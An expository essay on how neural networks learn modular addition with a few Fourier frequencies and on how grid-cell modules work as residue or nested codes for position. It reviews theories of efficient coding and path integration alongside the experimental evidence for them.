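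However, other settings changed along with the modulus. In the networks without attention, the weight decay was 10,000 times smaller for the largest modulus than for the smallest, and the number of neurons was always eight times the modulus. If either of these also affects the number of frequencies, the curve doesn't show the effect of the modulus alone.

The same researchers tested whether waves describe deeper networks well. They trained networks with one to four layers, ten for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves. All ten networks kept perfect accuracy over a large range of settings. Deeper transformers also needed waves in a + b after the first layer.

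They also explained the looping embeddings that Zhong and colleagues had found in many transformers and left for later work. Each loop appears when a plot's horizontal axis comes from one frequency and its vertical axis comes from another.

Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer don't follow the logarithmic rule. They used all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding table or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues compared these designs over moduli 59 to 66 with the same width, learning rate and weight decay, so the difference must have come from the design. They say they don't know why the design has this effect.

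The one-hot networks are what coding theory would predict. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* compares hand-built networks for a 23-hour clock, each with 128 neurons of the same strength. The average loss fell as the number of frequencies rose, from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. This fits the theorem of Morwani and colleagues that the largest margin needs every frequency.

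Networks with an embedding table probably use so few frequencies because their neurons share the table, though nobody has proved this. In a one-hot network, each neuron has its own input weights, so a neuron at frequency 5 doesn't reduce the weight available to a neuron at frequency 1. With an embedding table, every neuron receives the numbers through the same table, and each frequency kept there takes up part of a limited total weight. If a frequency fades from the table, all the neurons lose it at once. A second hidden layer may have a similar effect, since all its neurons take input from the same first layer.

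In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how these resources affect the number of frequencies a network keeps. Their networks had an embedding table followed by two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and typically kept three to five frequencies. More frequencies survived when the embedding had more dimensions, and fewer survived under stronger weight decay. With no weight decay, all the frequencies survived, but the network failed to generalise. The falling weight decay in McCracken and colleagues' experiments could therefore explain part of their curve.

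Ding and colleagues also removed all but a few frequencies from a network. The network couldn't do the task with one frequency and still had a considerable loss with two, but its loss was close to zero with three. The need for distance between codewords therefore sets a rough minimum on the number of frequencies. The embedding size and weight decay affect how far above that minimum a network ends up, but the bound on m doesn't include either.

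### Which frequencies?

On a clock with a prime number of hours, symmetry gives a complete answer to which frequency a network should favour, and the answer is none. Multiply every number on the 13-hour clock by 5. The sum 9 + 7 = 3 becomes 6 + 9 = 2, which is also correct. The new labels obey the same addition table because u(a + b) = ua + ub. But a wave that had frequency 5 when plotted against the old labels has frequency 1 against the new ones, since

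cos(2π · 5g/13) = cos(2π · 1 · (5g)/13).

When the modulus is prime, multiplying every label by a suitable constant turns any nonzero frequency into any other. The labels are interchangeable if the inputs are one-hot and the starting weights and training examples are random. Over many runs, networks should therefore learn each nonzero frequency equally often, but symmetry can't predict which ones a network will learn in a particular run.

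Relabelling cannot turn every set of frequencies into every other set of the same size. On the 13-hour clock, it can turn the pair {1, 5} into {2, 3} or {4, 6}, but not into {1, 2}. These three pairs have the best margin of the 15 possible pairs, 1.31, and no symmetry rules out a preference for them. If trained networks chose such sets more often than chance, that would be evidence for coding theory over a plain lottery. McCracken and colleagues assume no such preference in their bound, which treats the frequencies as independent random draws.

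When the modulus is composite, symmetry also allows networks to prefer some frequencies over others, but doesn't predict that they will. On the 12-hour clock, frequency 4 gives the pointer three positions and frequency 1 gives it twelve, and no relabelling can change that. Across 5,000 networks trained on the 66-hour clock, McCracken and colleagues found a preference for frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

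### How the starting weights decide

A fair lottery can still have a winner that someone could work out from the starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* does this for a network with one hidden layer, squaring and one-hot inputs, where both numbers share the same input weights. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. At each frequency, a neuron has an input wave with amplitude α and phase φ, and an output wave with amplitude β and phase ψ. By Gromov's rule about phases, the two waves work together when ψ = 2φ, and the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far they are from this. While all the weights are small, training on the full table gives

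rate of change of α ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D

rate of change of β ≈ p · α² · cos D,

and it also turns the phases so that D moves towards zero.

Each frequency follows these equations independently of the others. If D is small, both amplitudes grow, and they grow faster as they get larger. If D is more than a quarter turn, they shrink until the phases have turned far enough. A small early lead therefore becomes a very large one. The paper proves that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability. When the starting amplitudes differ, a larger one also helps a frequency dominate. Earlier proofs showed that each neuron ends up with a single frequency, and this result helps predict which one.

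The experiment used 512 ReLU neurons and a 23-hour clock, which has 11 frequencies. All 11 appeared, as expected if each neuron draws its frequency independently, because the chance that 512 such draws would miss any frequency is negligible.

The same reasoning fails for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which also had 512 hidden neurons. If each neuron had independently drawn one of the 56 frequencies, all 56 would have appeared more than 99% of the time, but the network used only five. The draws can't have been independent, which is further evidence that a shared embedding table changes the competition.

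Ding and colleagues studied that shared competition directly. They measured the strength of each frequency in the random starting table, then trained 50 networks from that table, changing the other starting weights and the training examples each time. They repeated this with ten tables. The correlation between a frequency's starting strength and its survival rate was 0.85.

They also intervened on the starting tables, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. A frequency made much stronger than the rest survived nearly 100% of the time, and one made much weaker rarely survived. In another test, they made two frequencies strong and left the others near zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but sometimes a frequency that started near zero did too.

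The starting embedding table doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive. If it did, each frequency would survive in all 50 runs or in none. The outcome may also depend on how the embedding aligns with later layers. Ding and colleagues found that a frequency's growth over the first few training steps also mattered, and used it together with starting strength to sort survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But with four survivors out of 29 frequencies, always guessing that a frequency dies would be right 86% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of predictive power unless the test used balanced groups.

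The two studies also describe the competition differently. In the equations above, each frequency grows at its own rate and none slows another down. Ding and colleagues fitted linear equations to the frequencies' strengths, allowing each frequency to influence the others, and found that some pairs helped each other while others competed. Both descriptions could be right, since the equations above apply to early training, when the weights are tiny, and the fit covers the later stages, when the frequencies have to reduce the loss together.

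### What breaks the tie

The network is equally likely to learn any frequency only because one-hot inputs contain all frequencies at equal strength. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues use a more general encoding. They fix a list of numbers x, with one entry for each group element, and represent each element by a shifted copy of x. If x has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, this is one-hot encoding. If the group is cyclic and x varies smoothly around it, low frequencies are stronger than high ones, and relabelling the elements no longer leaves the inputs unchanged.

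Their analysis uses alternating gradient flow, a description of training from very small weights that Kunin and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each neuron is either dormant, with weights near zero, or active. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The dormant neurons turn towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error, while the loss hardly changes.
2. The neurons that have found the best direction grow quickly and reduce the loss until they have nothing left to gain.

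The loss therefore falls like a staircase. For a network that must combine a sequence of L group elements, Marchetti and colleagues prove that the next irrep to be learned is the remaining one with the highest value of

‖x̂(ρ)‖^(L+1) / (C_ρ d_ρ)^((L−1)/2).

Here the matrix x̂(ρ) is the Fourier coefficient of the encoding at the irrep ρ, and ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The irrep has dimension d_ρ, and C_ρ is 1 if the irrep is real and 2 otherwise.

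With one-hot inputs, ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the same for every irrep, so a real irrep of dimension 1 has an advantage over a real irrep of dimension 4 by a factor of 4^((L−1)/2), which is 2 for sequences of two elements and 16 for sequences of five. The encoding can reverse this order if it gives the four-dimensional irrep a large enough coefficient. For two elements, that coefficient must be more than 26% larger than the one-dimensional irrep's, because 1.26³ is about 2. For five elements, it must be about 59% larger.

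The theorem assumes that no two irreps have the same value. This holds for almost every encoding, but it fails in the most studied case, one-hot clock addition with an odd modulus, where all the frequencies have the same value. In that case, the starting weights determine which frequencies the network uses, which is consistent with the relabelling argument.

In experiments, networks learned irreps one at a time in the predicted order, for both commutative and non-commutative groups. The researchers had made this easier by choosing encodings with well-separated strengths. They also tested the effect of dimension using one-hot inputs (shifted to average zero) on the six symmetries of a triangle. The delay between learning the one-dimensional and the two-dimensional irrep grew as the sequences got longer. But they had to change the size of the starting weights and the learning rate between lengths,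 so the delays don't measure the bias alone.

The proof requires a non-linear step that contains an L-th power, because the network has to multiply L inputs together. For pairs, this is a squared term, which the tanh function lacks near zero. Networks using tanh on pairs seemed to learn several irreps at about the same time. Seeing the theory's pattern break down here is useful, because the theory doesn't cover this case.

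Long sequences also need many neurons. A network with one hidden layer can solve the task for L numbers on an n-hour clock with (L + 1) · 2^(L−1) · ⌊n/2⌋ neurons, if its non-linear step raises its input to the L-th power. On a 13-hour clock, that is 36 neurons for two numbers and 1,344 for six. For four numbers on a 47-hour clock, it is 920, compared with 2,944 in the earlier theorem of Li and colleagues. Marchetti and colleagues show that this design can't avoid exponential growth in general. They also construct a recurrent network, which reads one element at a time and needs the same hidden width for any sequence length. They don't prove that training finds this solution, but recurrent networks they trained on pairs of clocks developed a similar block structure.

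The dimension rule may explain why the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained in 2023 learned irreps in an irregular order. Marchetti and colleagues argue that the order exists but is hard to see for pairs of elements. For permutations of five objects, the formula gives the sign irrep a value of 1, the four-dimensional irreps 0.5, the five-dimensional ones 0.45 and the six-dimensional one 0.41. The values after the first are so close that chance differences in the starting weights could easily change the order. This explanation is plausible but untested on the 2023 networks, which used ReLU and did not start from vanishingly small weights.

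The formula also can't explain why those networks preferred the standard irrep to its sign-multiplied version, because it gives both the same value when the inputs are one-hot. The circuit sizes that Wu and colleagues worked out are still the better explanation.

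## Grid cells as a residue code for position

A rat may forage over distances of 100 metres to a kilometre, but each of its grid cells fires again after a much shorter distance. By 2008, researchers had measured grid periods of about 30 to 70 centimetres, and the trend along the entorhinal cortex suggested that the longest were between 1 and 10 metres. The cells in a module share the same period, so their activity can indicate where the animal is within a period but not which period it is in.

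Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, showed that several grid modules together can record a position very well. They simplified the floor to a line, on which a module with period λ stores the position x as the remainder x mod λ. Modules with different periods then form a residue code, just as the remainders modulo 3 and 4 together identify an hour on a 12-hour clock.

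### Long distances from short periods

If five modules have periods of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps, and each module has one cell for every possible remainder, the code uses 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 = 28 cells, of which five are active at any time. No two of the periods share a factor, so by the Chinese remainder theorem the combination of active cells doesn't repeat until the animal has gone 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps. Position 1,000, for example, has the remainders (0, 1, 0, 6, 10). A code with one cell for each position would need 2,310 cells to cover the same distance. A sixth module with period 13 would add 13 cells and extend the range to 30,030 steps.

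At position 1,001, the remainders are (1, 2, 1, 0, 0). The code is convenient for tracking movement because, as in clock addition with remainders, nothing is carried from one module to another.

Real grid periods aren't whole numbers, and noise blurs the phases. Fiete and colleagues give an example with periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres. The exact phases don't repeat for more than 23 metres. But after 108 centimetres they are all within 1 centimetre of their starting values, so a system with 1 centimetre of uncertainty would confuse the two positions.

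No formula gives the range under these conditions, so the researchers computed it. They assumed 12 modules with periods from 30 to 74 centimetres and phases accurate to a fifth of a period. These modules could identify a position to within 6 centimetres over about 2 kilometres. They estimated that roughly 50,000 neurons could cover a square with sides of that length, whereas it would take about 10 billion idealised place cells with one field each, far more than the around one million neurons in a rat's hippocampus.

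The range depends heavily on the number of modules. In the researchers' fit, each extra module multiplied it by about 2.7. Later recordings found four or five modules along up to half of the region. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, extrapolated from these to a total of about ten. At the fitted rate, ten modules would reduce the range from 2 kilometres to about 270 metres. Five would reduce it to about 2 metres, hardly longer than a single large period.

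### Correcting errors

If the code's range is much longer than the animal needs, an out-of-range position reveals an error, as it did with the extra remainder modulo 5 on the 12-hour clock. The brain could also use the spare range to correct the error. Fiete and colleagues consider a rat that never goes beyond position 250 and periods of 15, 17, 19 and 22 steps, whose combination of remainders repeats only after 106,590 steps. Position 200 has the remainders (5, 13, 10, 2). If noise changes the third remainder from 10 to 11, the combination becomes (5, 13, 11, 2), which belongs to position 22,640, far out of range.

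To find the faulty module, a decoder can ignore each module in turn and work out the position from the other three:

| Module ignored | Period 15 | Period 17 | Period 19 | Period 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position from the other three** | 1,322 | 3,830 | 200 | 3,260 |

Only the correct answer is within range. The error is easy to catch because a tiny change in one phase shifts the position a long way. In a place code, a small error gives a neighbouring position, which is just as plausible as the true one.

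Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011), in the *Supporting Information* to their paper on this code, calculated how much the grid code gains over a code with one field per neuron. They gave both codes the same number of neurons, equally noisy, and the same range L. They then compared the Fisher information, which limits how precisely any decoder can estimate the position. With similar tuning, the grid code had more by a factor of

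(L/λ)².

For a range of 10 metres and periods of about 50 centimetres, this is 400, which would allow errors 20 times smaller. The gain holds only if L is much longer than the periods and much shorter than the code's full range. If L is about one period, each cell has only one field and the advantage disappears. If L is close to the full range, almost every combination of phases represents a valid position, so errors can't be detected. Even between these limits, the grid code doesn't achieve all the local precision that its Fisher information would allow, because it uses some of its capacity to correct large errors.

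The researchers illustrated the difference with pictures, treating the brightness of each pixel as a position between 0 and 255. They added noise, decoded the result, and repeated this on the output for 20 rounds. The single-field code left the pictures badly degraded, but the grid code, with 18 periods between 10 and 78, kept them close to the originals. An animal that keeps updating an estimate of its position faces a similar build-up of errors.

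Correction also requires the modules to make different errors. If the animal overestimates its own movement by one step, all four remainders go up by 1. Position 200 becomes (6, 14, 11, 3), which is the correct code for 201, so no decoder could detect the error. Lykken, Kanter and colleagues, in *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping*, report that modules in the brain are functionally independent. A residue code needs this independence, but the finding doesn't establish that the modules' noise is also independent.

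### Holding a position in memory

An animal must also remember its position while it stands still. In the standard model, a continuous attractor network, connections between neurons sustain a different pattern of activity for each position. Noise makes the pattern wander, and small flaws in the connections make it drift. A network with a limited number of especially stable patterns resists noise, but it can store only that many positions. Packing the stable patterns closer together improves resolution until noise can push the network from one pattern to the next.

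*High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes* (Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues, 2025) explains this tradeoff by counting how often neurons switch on or off as the position moves from one end of a track to the other. A neuron with one field switches at most twice, so N neurons switch at most 2N times. The more stable patterns the network stores along the track, the fewer switches there can be between neighboring patterns. If each neuron has ten fields, the limit rises to 20N, and the network has room for ten times as many patterns with the same number of switches between neighbors.

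In simulations, 4,096 neurons with periodic fields could hold a position on a one-metre track to within millimetres, even though the researchers set a tenth of the neurons at random at every step. As they added fields, the drift shrank slightly more slowly than expected from their number, probably because the stored patterns interfered with each other.

This is a strong argument against giving each neuron a single field. The case for lattices is weaker, because the count depends on how many fields a neuron has, not on whether they are evenly spaced. The researchers also built the modules into the network by making groups of neurons share a period.

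### Modules that refine each other

A set of periods can also work like the digits of a number. In this nested code, the module with the longest period gives a rough position and each shorter one refines it. Wei and colleagues give the example of an animal that needs to know its position on an 8-metre track to within 1 metre. A place code needs eight cells to do this, while a nested code needs only six. One pair of cells distinguishes the two halves of the track, a second pair distinguishes the halves of each half, and a third pair distinguishes the halves of each quarter.

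Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012), in *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential*, worked out how quickly the periods can shrink. If a module has period λₖ, a decoder typically misjudges the position by λₖ/√J, where J is the module's Fisher information when its period is scaled to 1. The next period must be longer than this error, or the decoder can't tell which repeat the animal is in. This gives the rule

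λₖ₊₁ = C · λₖ/√J,

where C is a safety factor of at least 1. If every module has the same number of similar cells, J is the same for all of them, so the ratio between successive periods is constant. In their simulations, adding finer modules reduced the error when C was 20 but not when C was 1.

This rule makes the ratio constant but does not determine its value. Wei and colleagues obtained a value by minimising the number of cells. If each firing field has width l and the decoder uses only the most active cell in each module, its position estimate is uncertain by about l, so l can be at most the next period, λₖ₊₁. A module on a line needs about λₖ/l cells to cover one period. With the widest allowed fields, this number is λₖ/λₖ₊₁, the ratio r between the two periods.

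The total number of cells is therefore proportional to the sum of the ratios, while the resolution R depends on their product. For a fixed product, the sum is smallest when all the ratios are equal. Reaching resolution R then takes ln R/ln r modules, and the number of cells is proportional to

r/ln r,

which is smallest at r = e, or about 2.72. On a floor, the cells have to cover an area, so r² replaces r in the numerator. The best ratio is then √e, or about 1.65. For a decoder that combines the information from all the cells, Wei and colleagues calculated a best ratio of about 1.44.

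The same argument gives the shape of the lattice. The fields of the next module must be at least l apart to avoid ambiguity, so discs of diameter l centred on them can't overlap. The code needs the fewest cells when the discs are packed as tightly as possible, and in the tightest packing of equal discs on a plane, their centres form a triangular lattice.

The residue and nested readings make different predictions about range and damage. In a nested code, the longest period has to be about as long as the area the animal needs to represent, while in a residue code the periods can all be much shorter. On an 18-metre track, the largest environment tested by 2015, some periods were at least 10 metres, which fits the nested reading.

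If an animal with a nested code lost its long-period modules, it would no longer know roughly where it was but could still detect small movements. Fiete and colleagues predict that in a residue code, losing more modules than the code can spare would harm navigation about equally at all scales longer than the periods. An experiment that silenced chosen modules could distinguish the two codes.

### What the theory predicted, and when

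Most of these coding arguments appeared after the measurements they explain:

| Property | Measured | Derived from coding |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular lattice | 2005 | 2015 |
| Roughly constant ratio between periods | 2007 and 2012 | 2012 (that it is constant) and 2015 (its value) |
| Fewer cells in modules of longer period | 2012 | 2015 |
| Small angles between modules | 2012 | 2023 |
| Regular lattice in three dimensions | Not found in 2021 | 2015 |

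Barry and colleagues reported grid periods at three depths in 2007, and Wei and colleagues calculate an average ratio of 1.64 between successive periods from those data. The larger 2012 data set from Stensola and colleagues gives 1.42, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Mathis and colleagues submitted their paper in September 2011, so their prediction of a constant ratio came before the larger data set, but they did not predict a specific value that the new data could contradict.

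The ratios of 1.65 and 1.44 fit both data sets well, but a wide range of ratios would have fitted nearly as well. With the simpler decoder, any ratio from 1.43 to 1.96 needs at most 5% more cells than the minimum, and with the better decoder the range is 1.28 to 1.66. A measured ratio of 2.5 would have counted against the theory, but most ratios between 1.3 and 1.9 would have supported it. The ratio may not even be constant. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, note that recording several modules at once is difficult and that other sequences of periods may fit the data too.

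*A Theory for Efficient Coding of a Dynamic Trajectory Predicts non-Uniform Allocation* (Mosheiff, Agmon and colleagues, 2015) addresses the uneven numbers of cells across modules. Most earlier theories had assumed or derived equal numbers, but Stensola and colleagues had found many more cells in modules with short periods. Those counts weren't meant to be precise, and the experimenters' sampling probably biased them.

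The explanation is that the animal moves. It takes longer to cross a large period than a small one, so its phase in a long-period module changes slowly and a decoder can collect spikes for longer. For an animal on a random walk, the squared error of the best estimate is proportional to λ/√n, where n is the number of cells. Keeping the error at the same fraction of the period in every module then requires

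n ∝ 1/λ².

When Mosheiff and colleagues optimised the whole code, each module had twice as many cells as the one with the next longer period, and the ratio between successive periods approached √2, or about 1.41, among the shorter periods. In a simulation with 10,000 cells and ten modules, the module with the longest period had only ten cells, and the typical error was 1.3 centimetres. Dividing the cells equally made the error about 1.5 times as large, and reversing the allocation made it 3.4 times as large.

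The theory also predicts that cells reading the grid code combine spikes over about a millisecond from the module with the shortest period and up to about a second from the module with the longest. This is a better test of the theory than the cell counts because the theorists made the prediction before anyone had tested it.

The small angles between modules were also measured before they were derived. Dorrell and Whittington say their group's derivation matches the measurements, which were more than a decade old by then. Lykken and colleagues have since added newer measurements.

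In the clearest forecast, Wei and colleagues wrote in 2015 that if flying bats had three-dimensional grids, the packing argument would predict fields arranged like one of the two densest stackings of spheres, and a smaller ratio between periods than on a floor. According to Dorrell and Whittington, cells later recorded in three dimensions had several scattered fields instead. If efficient packing explains the lattice on a floor, it is hard to see why it wouldn't apply in the air, even if defenders of the theory could reply that the forecast was conditional and that these cells don't form a three-dimensional grid system.

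Theories of how neural circuits work did better at predicting some features in advance. Before grid cells were discovered, Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed that an attractor network could represent a large space by reusing the same cells periodically. Their model correctly predicted a lattice, but a square one instead of the hexagonal one later observed. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* recounts how other theorists predicted separate modules before recordings confirmed them. They reasoned that a single attractor network can't support several periods at once. Neither prediction came from asking which code is most efficient.

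### The case against efficiency alone

Dorrell and Whittington mainly object that the most efficient code for position wouldn't use grid cells. All the cells in a module share the same lattice, so if one can't distinguish two places, none of them can. In the 28-cell code, each of the 11 cells in the last module responds the same way at positions 0 and 11. If the cells had different patterns of fields, some could distinguish places that others can't.

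The 28-cell code has one active cell in each of its five modules, which allows 2,310 combinations. If any five cells could be active together, there would be 98,280 combinations, more than 42 times as many, and the closest ones would be no harder to tell apart than the closest in the residue code. Two different sets of five cells always differ in at least one active cell, and some positions in the residue code also differ in only one. For example, positions 0 and 210 differ only in the active cell of the period-11 module.

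Dorrell and Whittington optimised the activity of simulated neurons to see which codes are best under different conditions. With more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells with one field each were always the best. With few neurons, the best code depended on the decoder. Place cells were again best for a linear decoder, which can only add up weighted activity, while cells with several scattered fields were best for a more flexible decoder, which can respond to particular combinations of cells. Modules of grid cells appeared only when the researchers also required that movement could be used to update the code.

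Some efficiency models produce triangular lattices, usually because their objective favours one spatial frequency. But they don't produce proper modules, because the lattices within one population fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, a pattern experimenters haven't observed in animals.

Data from real modules also support the objection. *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules enhances encoding* (Redman, Acosta-Mendoza et al., 2025) found that cells in the same module differ slightly in period and orientation. In simulations with about the same amount of variation, decoders located the animal more accurately, even from a single module. This is what we'd expect if a perfectly shared lattice wastes information.

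Sanzeni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Complete coverage of space favors modularity of the grid system* that sharing a lattice helps the cells in a module cover space. If all the cells have the same period and orientation, covering one repeating unit of the lattice covers the whole floor. If their lattices differ, the fields become misaligned over long distances and leave gaps where no cell is active. Larger differences therefore shrink the area a module can cover without gaps.

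This is a reason for cells to be similar once a module exists, but it doesn't show that modules are the best code. Full coverage only requires at least one cell to be active at each location, and a code can do that without distinguishing between locations. In the same model, adding neurons also closes gaps, and the chance that a gap remains falls exponentially with the number added.

Which code counts as efficient also depends on the task. Ost and Reynaud-Bouret (2023) asked in *Neural Coding as a Statistical Testing Problem* how long an observer must watch n neurons to tell two positions apart. Grid cells can distinguish positions as little as about 1/2ⁿ of the track apart, compared with about 1/n for place cells. But a fixed set of place cells takes less time to distinguish positions that are further apart, and it isn't clear that any single grid code achieves the best possible speed at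 every distance. An animal that mostly needs to tell its nest from a feeding site may gain little from fine resolution.

### Modules from local interactions

The existence of modules may not need a coding explanation. In 2025 Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete (who also co-wrote the 2008 paper on the residue code) proposed that modules form because of how cells interact during development. Many properties of the cells change smoothly along the entorhinal cortex, but the grid period changes in steps. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* explains that in their theory, called peak selection, a smooth gradient combined with competition between nearby cells produces sharply separated modules. Roughly, the local interactions favour only certain periods, so the period stays the same over a stretch of the gradient and then jumps to the next favoured value.

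The outcome hardly depends on the exact values of most of the model's settings, which makes the model plausible for developing tissue. Urdapilleta, Si and Treves (2017) had already simulated a similar model in *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells*, where cells that would have a continuous range of periods on their own formed modules when connected.

The accounts differ most clearly on the ratios between periods. Khona and colleagues predict ratios close to those of neighbouring whole numbers, such as 3:2 and 4:3, so the ratio should change from one pair of modules to the next. Wei and colleagues predict the same ratio for every pair. Dorrell and Whittington's group predicts that the periods avoid simple ratios, because these limit the distance that a residue code can cover without ambiguity. For example, the combined pattern of two modules with periods of 40 and 60 centimetres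 repeats every 120 centimetres.

Averages across animals can't settle this, because the average of 3:2 and 4:3 is 1.42, the same as the average ratio in the 2012 data. Researchers would need precise periods for at least three modules in one animal, and preferably the same measurements in many animals.

Comparing species or strains could also help. Wei and colleagues expect animals that travel further from home to have more modules and a longer largest period. In the developmental account, the number of modules and their periods depend on the gradient and the local interactions, so changing either in a growing animal should move the boundaries between modules, even if the animal's range stays the same. Both accounts could be partly right, because natural selection could have favoured tissue that happens to develop useful modules. But if the ratios follow whole numbers, efficient coding probably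 didn't set them.

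## What the need to update position adds

The most efficient code for position wouldn't use grid cells, but when an animal tracks its own movements, its brain also has to replace the code for the old position with the code for the new one after each step. This brings symmetry back into the argument, because steps across a floor form a group.

Dorrell and Whittington compare how hard this update is in different codes. If each place cell has one field, the active cell and the step together determine which cell should fire next. If cells have several scattered fields, the animal could be in any of the active cell's fields, and a step north from each may require a different cell to fire. The brain would then need a separate rule for every combination of active cells. In a grid module, all the cells share one lattice, so the same cell should fire after a step north whichever field the animal is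 in.

### The update equation

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, turned this requirement into an equation. Let g(x) be the list of N firing rates at position x. For each step Δx there must be a matrix W(Δx) such that

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)g(x) for every x.

The words "for every x" are what make this demanding, because the same matrix has to work everywhere on the floor.

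Suppose the animal takes a step Δ₁ and then a step Δ₂. The two updates multiply g(x) by W(Δ₁) and then by W(Δ₂). A single step of Δ₁ + Δ₂ leads to the same place, so

W(Δ₁ + Δ₂)g(x) = W(Δ₂)W(Δ₁)g(x).

This holds at every x, so the two sides agree on every activity pattern the code uses. On those patterns, W(0) changes nothing and W(−Δx) undoes W(Δx). The matrices therefore represent the group of translations, just as turns of a pointer represent addition on a clock.

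Steps across a floor commute, so these matrices do too. If the activity also has to stay within limits however far the animal goes, there are coordinates in which a step only multiplies each coordinate by a number λ(Δx). These numbers must satisfy

λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = λ(Δ₁)λ(Δ₂),

and the only continuous solutions that neither grow nor fade with distance are exp(ik·Δx). The vector k gives the direction and frequency of a plane wave. Firing rates are real numbers, so the waves pair up into sines and cosines:

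g(x) = a₀ + Σ_d [a_d sin(k_d·x) + b_d cos(k_d·x)].

Here a₀, a_d and b_d are lists of N numbers, one for each neuron. Each frequency takes up two of the N dimensions, so N neurons can hold fewer than N/2 frequencies.

For example, a wave with a period of 40 centimetres makes a quarter turn every 10 centimetres. The matrix for a 10-centimetre step turns (cos, sin) into (−sin, cos) at every position.

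The derivation follows the one for the clock, except that taking n steps in one direction across a floor doesn't bring you back to the start, so k can be any vector instead of one of n frequencies.

Limits on activity are also needed, because a code that stores position by size also passes the test. One example is g(x) = (1, x). A step Δ adds Δ times the first entry to the second, which is the same linear operation at every position. Wrapping rules this code out on a clock, but on a floor it fails only because a firing rate can't grow forever. Dorrell and colleagues exclude it by treating the floor as a small part of a very large torus, which wraps.

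The equation doesn't exclude place cells either. One-hot encoding, the clock's version of place cells, satisfies it because the matrix Sᵇ moves the spike by b hours from any starting number. The code's n coordinates hold all n waves. The equation only becomes restrictive when there are too few neurons to hold that many.

### From waves to grid modules

Random mixtures of waves satisfy the equation but look nothing like grid cells. Dorrell and colleagues therefore searched the allowed codes for the best one under further conditions: firing rates can't be negative, each neuron has a fixed budget for its average squared firing rate, and different positions should have different codes.

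A cosine falls to −1, so a neuron whose firing rate follows a cosine needs a constant offset of 1 to keep the rate from going negative. This offset uses two-thirds of the budget without helping to distinguish positions. Adding a second wave at twice the frequency and half the strength raises the lowest point to −0.75, so a smaller offset is enough. The share of the budget that varies with position then rises from 33% to 53%. More harmonics help further, and together they give evenly spaced firing fields.

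Each neuron now needs many frequencies, but the population can hold only a limited number. The neurons can all use the same frequencies if their firing patterns are shifted copies of each other, as they are in a grid module, because a shift changes a wave's phase but not its frequency.

The triangular shape comes from the range of useful frequencies. Very long waves hardly vary over the area the animal visits, and very short ones separate positions that are too close together to matter. On a plane, the frequencies in between form a ring, and a triangular lattice of frequencies fits the most points into this ring. This gives a triangular lattice of firing fields. Dorrell and colleagues support these steps with simulations and partly heuristic arguments.

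None of this yet gives more than one module. That depends on how the objective rewards the distance d between the codes of two positions. In their full objective, each pair of positions adds a penalty proportional to

exp(−d²/2σ²),

where σ is roughly the distance at which a decoder can tell two codes apart. Increasing d from 0 to σ cuts this factor from 1 to 0.61, but increasing it from 3σ to 4σ only cuts it from 0.011 to 0.0003. There is almost nothing to gain from separating positions that are already well separated. If the objective rewarded d² instead, the second change would be worth seven times as much as the first.

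Under the full objective, the most valuable improvement is separating positions that one module encodes alike, such as two that are a whole period apart. A second module does this best if its period is not in a simple ratio to the first module's. Frequencies are then closely related within each module, which keeps firing rates from going negative, but unrelated between modules.

Dorrell and Whittington varied these conditions one at a time. They call an objective linear if it is a linear function of how similar the codes are, and nonlinear if it levels off like the one above. The best codes were:

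| Objective | Must support path integration? | More neurons than positions | Few neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | No | Place cells | Place cells |
| **Linear** | Yes | Place cells | One module of aligned grid cells |
| **Nonlinear** | No | Place cells | Cells with several scattered fields |
| **Nonlinear** | Yes | Place cells | Several modules of aligned grid cells |

Only one of the eight combinations matches what experimenters find in animals. The column for few neurons shows that path integration aligns the lattices and that the nonlinear objective favours codes that combine cells.

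Whether a rat counts as having few neurons depends on how much space its code must cover. A box one metre square contains 400 positions at a resolution of 5 centimetres, and a rat has tens of thousands of grid cells. By the table's logic, a code built for that box alone would use place cells. The explanation therefore works only if the rat's code is suited to much larger spaces than most laboratories offer.

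### How well supported is the explanation?

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models of this kind in which several aligned modules are the best solution. Both use the objective that their group proposed, so the second model is not fully independent support. An *eLife* reviewer of their paper suggested that if path integration and efficiency explain a single module, a different theory might be needed to explain why there are several. Dorrell and Whittington replied that theirs was the simplest current account but could be wrong. One alternative is the developmental theory of Khona and colleagues, in which modules form through local interactions.

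The reviewers also thought the paper overstated the evidence that grid cells are used for path integration. In the most precise experiment, removing one type of receptor from part of the brain in mice disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact, and impaired path integration. One reviewer noted that the results could be interpreted in other ways, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down their claims.

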